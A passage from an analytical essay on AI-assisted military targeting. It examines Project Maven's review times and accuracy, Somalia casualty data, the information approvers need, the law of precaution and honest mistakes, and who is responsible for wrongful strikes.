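Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because neither the software nor the approval records are public. Both accounts describe software that supplies names and people who must check them, but they differ on what the check consisted of. Officers may have spent only 20 seconds on an examination even if a rule required it to be independent. The interviews are evidence of what happened in practice, but they come from only six people.

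### Review time and recognition accuracy

American officials have described similar pressure on time. In her book *Project Maven*, the journalist Katrina Manson quotes one who said that the technology took the United States from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and to as many as 5,000 with language models. techyes' *Project maven military ai katrina manson* relays the figures. If one commander approved every target in turn, without sleep, the time for each would be:

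| Targets a day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds |

Headquarters can divide the work among its staff. Having one person review each of 5,000 targets a day for half an hour would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 people on eight-hour shifts. The United States could find 300 people, but it was cutting civilian protection staff while Maven was speeding up the rest of the process. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

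Some targets allow more time for a decision than others. A launcher preparing to fire may justify a decision within a minute. Laurie Blank, formerly a special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different, especially when the attacker chose when to start. Waiting a day to check the school would have harmed the United States very little compared with delaying its response to a missile.

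Published figures for Maven's object recognition are old. Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024 put its accuracy at about 60%, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts scored 84%. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. An officer blamed the training data. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The gap between accuracy and reported confidence is still a good reason to test any new model on the terrain where crews will use it.

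As with Patriot in 2003, many of the targets a system proposes can be wrong even when its error rate is low. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software finds 60 of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles for launchers. It therefore proposes 159 vehicles, of which 99, or 62%, are not launchers. An approver needs to know the percentage of proposed targets that are wrong in the area in question.

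### Somalia before and after Maven

If faster targeting were also more accurate, civilian deaths per strike should fall. In November 2026, the casualty monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept tested this by comparing strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports their figures, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

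| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 extra deaths came from more strikes and about 19 from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be chance. If the share went from 9 of 64 strikes to 31 of 153, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

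Strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived, and other things changed too. Earlier in 2017 President Donald Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The old rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, American forces could now attack anyone they considered a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whether or not that person threatened the United States, with less vetting by other agencies. Lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors.

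These changes could explain the whole increase. The looser rules also applied during the last months of the "before" period, so a simple comparison of the two periods is even harder to interpret.

The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars collects and grades local reports, then gives a range. For the whole American campaign since 2007, its *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths, while the US military has confirmed five. Growing attention from human rights groups after 2017 may have uncovered more deaths, and fighting may have made some areas harder to reach.

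Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, which The Intercept acknowledges makes AI's part in civilian harm nearly impossible to establish. Manson reports that the early models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain and difficult conditions, and sometimes below 10%. She gives no figure for Somalia, where the drone footage first used for training was recorded.

The study is weak evidence that Maven made individual strikes more dangerous to civilians. It is better evidence against the claim that AI made them safer, since a large improvement would probably have shown up even in figures this rough. Palantir says Maven's technology helps protect civilians. The Pentagon could test that claim by publishing, for each past strike, whether AI proposed the target and what investigators later found there. It has rarely disclosed even whether AI proposed the target. In 2024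 a Central Command official said Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes.

### What the approver should see

The person approving a target needs four pieces of information beside the label. For the Minab site, a screen could have shown roughly this:

| Item | What the screen could have shown |
|---|---|
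| Last observation | "Latest image in this file: about seven years old" |
| Source of the label | "Main intelligence database, entered years ago, not rechecked" |
| Evidence against | "2019 analyst's note: site modified. School website lists this location" |
| What the software inferred | "Priority for day one, assuming the label is right. Label not tested" |

The date given for a label should be the date of the photograph or sighting that supports it, not the date someone last opened or copied the file. At Minab, several reviews that changed nothing could have made the record look well maintained.

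An empty "evidence against" field can mean that a search found nothing or that nobody searched. The screen should distinguish the two and list what the search covered. The 2019 note would have appeared only if the software could read data from the tool in which the analyst wrote it, so those databases must be connected first.

When the proposed target is a person, the screen should show separate figures for identity and location, and the time of the last sighting. An officer who reads "Probably a militant, last located at home five hours ago" is more likely to check again than one who sees a single score of 90. The screen should also show the reasons for the identity score, so that the officer can see when it is based mostly on data from a second-hand phone.

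Software could also enforce a limit on the age of imagery, much as air traffic displays stop moving a symbol after a few missed updates. If the latest image of a pre-planned target were more than, say, 30 days old, the target would stay off the strike list until an analyst had compared that image with a new one. Commanders could override the limit for a target that was about to fire, an exception that would not have covered an elementary school beside an old naval base. The system would record who overrode the limit and why.

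## Judging an authorisation afterwards

The law of armed conflict sets no age limit on imagery, though one would give a reviewer something definite to check. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and lawyers disagree about what follows if an attacker did that and was still wrong.

### The duties to verify and to cancel

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so it depends on the information, time and equipment at hand. A commander may rely on intelligence from others but must still assess how reliable it is. For operations at sea or in the air,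 the article requires "all reasonable precautions", which lawyers usually read as slightly less demanding than "everything feasible".

Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The text does not limit this duty to planners, so it covers an operator who notices the mistake after someone else has approved the attack.

The United States has not joined the protocol. But the ICRC regards the duty of precaution as customary law, which binds all states, according to Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026).

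The protocol also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The same applies to buildings that civilians normally use, such as schools. The protocol sets no threshold for doubt. Britain accepted the rule on people only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in July 2023, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

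This presumption would have done little to protect the school in Minab, because the reviewers were highly confident that it was a naval site. They would have needed to see how old the record was before they could doubt it.

Courts judge a commander's decision without hindsight. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a stricter test in the trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, it considered what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Under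 that test, a commander cannot rely on a false belief that an easy check would have corrected.

### Must an honest mistake also be reasonable?

A week after Iran shot down PS752, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic considered whether an attacker who mistakes civilians for a military target breaks the law. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) summarises his answer. An attacker whose mistake is honest but unreasonable has failed to take feasible precautions, and so has broken the law. No rule deals directly with a mistake that is both honest and reasonable, but Milanovic thinks the rules taken together excuse it.

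Milanovic illustrates the difference with two attacks from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. In the first, an American bomber crew using an outdated map hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it was a Yugoslav military supply office. He considers that mistake honest but probably unreasonable, because plenty of feasible checks would have caught it. In the second, a pilot aimed at a railway bridge without knowing that a train was about to cross it. The bomb hit the train. The bridge was still standing, so the pilot dropped another bomb, which also hit the train. Ten people died. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor recommended against an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether dropping the second bomb was reckless.

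Hathaway and Khan object that Milanovic does not say how to tell a reasonable mistake from an unreasonable one. They also think his test is close to negligence, which the ICRC does not accept as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The second objection is weaker, because Milanovic was mainly writing about whether a state has broken the law, and a state can break it without anyone committing a crime.

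Others hold that even a reasonable mistake is no excuse. Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike argues that a factually wrong classification cannot make a school a lawful target. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* likewise says that directly targeting the school is a clear violation of distinction, the rule that only military targets may be attacked. Opinio Juris doubts that a good-faith mistake breaches that rule, but says the strike almost certainly breached the duty of precaution.

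Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds modest support for the more lenient reading. For example, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held in 2005 that distinction depends partly on what the attacker believed. She rejects the argument that states' practice of paying victims of reasonable mistakes without admitting liability also supports this reading, because states do the same after obvious violations. In 1996 the United States paid $61.8 million, without admitting liability, to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air 655.

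Journalists identified the Minab school from public sources, so checking was feasible, and both sides of the disagreement would find a violation. They would reach different results only if the attackers had made every feasible check and still got it wrong.

Convicting a person is harder. Someone is negligent if they should have noticed a serious risk, and reckless if they noticed it and went ahead anyway. According to Hathaway and Khan, several international courts have accepted that recklessness is enough for a war crime, but the statute of the International Criminal Court requires more. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* notes disputes over whether the statute's defence of mistake covers any honest mistake or only a reasonable one.

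In July 2014 a missile destroyed the Malaysian airliner MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime* (Opinio Juris, 2014) argues that those responsible committed no war crime if they honestly believed the plane was a military aircraft, even if they were grossly negligent. Ordinary criminal law can be stricter. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder over MH17 and held that a mistake about the type of aircraft would not have excused them, because they had no legal right to take part in the fighting.

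The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) argues that the failure to check at Minab was so obvious that those responsible could hardly deny that they intended to attack civilians or consciously accepted the risk of doing so. That conclusion is too strong on the published evidence, because reviewers who were sure the label was correct were not knowingly taking that risk. It would apply to someone who knew that the imagery was seven years old and chose not to look for a newer picture.

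### "Used" and "available"

The US Navy reached opposite conclusions about whether the captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg acted prudently. Its findings show how much such a judgement depends on which information the reviewer takes into account.

The U.S. Department of Defense report on Vincennes found that Captain Rogers "acted in a prudent manner". It based this finding on the information he used to make his decision, the short time he had, and his belief that his ship and another were under threat.

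The investigators of the Gettysburg case judged the captain's decision to fire against the "totality of information available to" him, as TWZ quotes them, and found it wrong. They also called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to both Breaking Defense and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). (TWZ prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable", which is probably a slip.)

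| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information that counted | What the captain "used" | The "totality" of what was "available" to him |
| What the captain believed | A fighter was diving towards his ship | Cruise missiles were approaching |
| What the ship's systems or crew had | A civil code and a steady climb | Slow, high tracks and a log of IFF failures |
| Verdict | Prudent | Neither reasonable nor prudent |

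If each captain had been judged by the other's test, the verdicts might well have been reversed. Rogers would have had to answer for the correct altitude shown on consoles around him, and Gettysburg's captain could have said he acted on what he believed.

The meaning of "available" varies more than the table suggests. General Crist, endorsing the Vincennes report, wrote that Rogers decided correctly "given the facts which he had available to him". Elsewhere the report says that the information available to Rogers conflicted with the data available in the ship's system. In both places, what was "available" to Rogers means what his officers had told him. Breaking Defense says the Gettysburg test covers information available to the crew, which is broader than what was available to the captain. A reviewer who uses the word should specify who had the information and whether they could have passed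 it on in time.

The circumstances also differed. Rogers was in a gun battle and had less than four minutes. The Gettysburg investigators looked further back than the last minute, and faulted the captain for problems with his equipment and his crew's skills that he could have understood and reduced. They accepted that some earlier decisions that limited him were beyond his control. They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose.

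Both findings are administrative judgements, not court rulings on Article 57. In addition, Gettysburg's targets were American military jets, which the rules protecting civilians do not cover.

It would be fairer to judge an authorisation on what the captain or his team could have learned in time from a check they had reason to make than on only the information he used or on everything available on board. If only the information he used counted, a bad display would become an excuse, and a worse display a stronger one. Counting everything on board would put him at fault for missing a number on a distant console that nobody could have read to him in time.

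The costs can help to decide which checks those are. Suppose there was one chance in ten that the aircraft approaching Vincennes was an airliner with 290 people on board, and that reading its altitude twice would have revealed this half the time:

0.10 × 0.5 × 290 = 14.5 lives saved on average

Suppose also that the ten seconds this took raised the risk of losing 37 sailors by one percentage point. (Iraqi missiles had killed that many on the frigate USS Stark the year before.)

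0.01 × 37 = 0.37 lives lost on average

With these invented figures, the check was worth making unless the delay raised the risk to the sailors by more than 39 percentage points.

Admiral Crowe was right to object in 1988 that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle. But he also wrote that air defence officers should confirm important reports, such as a falling altitude, that arrive just as the captain is about to fire. Rogers's air defence officer had the readout in front of him, so this would have taken one check. Crist gave him a mild letter of censure for failing to verify what he told Rogers. Crowe recommended dropping the letter, the defense secretary had it withdrawn, and nobody was disciplined for the failure to read the altitude.

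### Civil aircraft

Peacetime law is stricter about airliners. In 1984, after the Soviet Union shot down KAL 007, governments adopted Article 3 bis, an amendment to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. It took effect in 1998. States must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and if they intercept one, they must not endanger the people on board. The article leaves states' rights under the UN Charter unchanged, including self-defence against an armed attack.

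Article 3 bis does not say what happens if the people who fired thought the aircraft was military. *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* says the general law of state responsibility apparently does not address such errors either. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) considers whether any honest mistake excuses the state or only a reasonable one. It also argues that an airliner's mere presence in Iran's airspace could not justify force in self-defence. Milanovic concluded that Iran's mistake was unreasonable even if it was honest, so Iran was responsible for violating the victims' human rights.

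In May 2025 ICAO's council found in the MH17 case that Russia had breached its obligations under air law. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September.

A hijacked airliner raises a harder problem, because the people who order the attack know that it is civil and that most of those on board are innocent. In January 2005 Germany passed a law that let its defence minister order the air force to shoot down such an aircraft, but only if the minister concluded that someone meant to use it to kill people and that nothing else could stop it. The law followed the 2001 attacks and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a light aircraft and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed, and turned out to have been confused and acting alone.

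The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck the law down, mainly on grounds of human dignity. If the state killed passengers to save people on the ground, it would be treating the passengers as objects in a rescue operation. The court rejected the argument that they would die anyway, since a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live. The earlier threshold formula, which compares numbers of deaths, therefore cannot be used in such a decision under German law.

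The court also doubted that a minister would know enough. A pilots' association had told it that interceptors can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, that visual contact is often difficult, and that judgements about a hijacker's aims usually remain speculative until the end. A cabin crew union added that the situation on board can change within seconds. The court accepted these points and concluded that officials cannot always establish the facts "with the necessary certainty". It did not say that they never could, and its ruling on dignity does not depend on this conclusion.

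United 93 supports the court's doubts. The judges warned that people on board might make shooting unnecessary, and the passengers had done so before Cheney first authorised it.

The court found that shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers, did not violate human dignity, because attackers can turn away or land. It still voided the whole provision, because the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons for disaster relief. (The court relaxed that restriction in 2012 but kept the ban on shooting down innocent passengers.) It did not decide whether a minister or pilot who shot down an airliner anyway would be guilty of a crime.

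### Who is responsible

Several people usually contribute to a wrong attack, and each has control over something different.

| Role | What they should answer for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Asking when a sensor last detected the target | "60 miles out" for an aircraft that had crashed |
| Operator | Reporting what the screen shows | A dive reported while the readout showed a climb |
| Commander | Finding out about faults and warning the crew | IFF failures that the new shift did not know about |
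| Designer and buyer | Software that labels tracks correctly and shows its data's age | Patriot's broad criteria for missiles |

Designers are the hardest to hold to account. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis. An American appeals court rejected their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because the law bars such claims when they arise from wartime combat.

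Some writers fear that AI will leave a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for a machine's mistake. Pacholska tests this idea with an imaginary army base whose automatic defences mistake fleeing villagers carrying machetes for attackers. In one version a commander approves the shot after checking with human sentries, who agree that the group is hostile, and in the other the weapon fires by itself. She argues that the state remains responsible for its forces' conduct, because a commander always authorises the use of the weapon. If armies fielded weapons that could change their own rules, she would treat them like organs of the state.

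Pacholska is right that a weapon's actions are still the state's when the weapon uses AI. But the state is responsible only if it also broke a rule. If reasonable mistakes do not count as violations, a state could buy software that hides the age of its data, and every operator misled by the software could claim to have acted reasonably. Pacholska acknowledges that the law on mistakes was already unclear before AI.

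One remedy is to apply the duty of precaution to the equipment as well as to each attack. Völkerrechtsblog argues that commanders must check the reliability of an AI system as well as the target, and that a person's presence is not enough if they rely on poorly tested software. Prosecutors at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had already written that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. Hathaway and Khan's article, which draws on more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian casualties, concludes that punishing individuals will not fix faulty systems, and puts more weight on the state's duty to correct them. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly attributes what happened at Minab to old intelligence combined with software built to turn intelligence into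 decisions quickly.

Responsibility for Minab may depend on whether the targeting software could already warn users about old data, which is still unclear. The Asser Institute wrote in March that systems like Maven can flag old data, so failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty of precaution. Later reports said that, after the strike, Palantir added functions for rechecking intelligence. If a warning existed and somebody left it off, the fault lies mainly with the users. Otherwise, it lies more with those who specified and bought the software, and with commanders who let staff assume that it checked for old data.

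### The records a reviewer needs

Reviewers can only apply these tests if they know what each person could see and when.

| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor returns | Whether a sensor detected anything, and when |
| Track history, with every change of number or label | When the wrong identity joined the track |
| What each screen showed and what its operator selected | What each person could have known |
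| Model version, settings and input data | Whether the software gives the same answer again |
| Voice calls and messages | What the approver heard |
| Times of approval, weapon release and any cancellation | Whether the approval was still valid |

The Vincennes inquiry had unusually good records. Analysts at a naval laboratory used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what operators had done at their consoles. Without the tapes, the inquiry would probably have accepted the account of several witnesses who agreed that the aircraft was diving. No such check was possible for the F/A-18 that Patriot missiles destroyed in 2003, because the battalion's recorders were not working.

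Someone outside the unit involved should keep the records and lead the review. After a 2019 American strike in Baghuz, Syria, the ground unit that had ordered the attack also assessed the civilian casualties, according to Hathaway and Khan. The Minab inquiry has a better arrangement because its leader, according to Lawfare, is a general from outside the chain of command of those involved. The Asser Institute suggests blockchain-based audit trails, which make later changes to a log easier to detect but cannot recover what a screen showed if nobody recorded it.

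With a full record, reviewers could replay the screens and voice calls for other qualified crews without revealing the outcome. If nine out of ten crews also fired, the reviewers should look mainly at the display and the training. If only one did, the original crew's decision would need much more justification.
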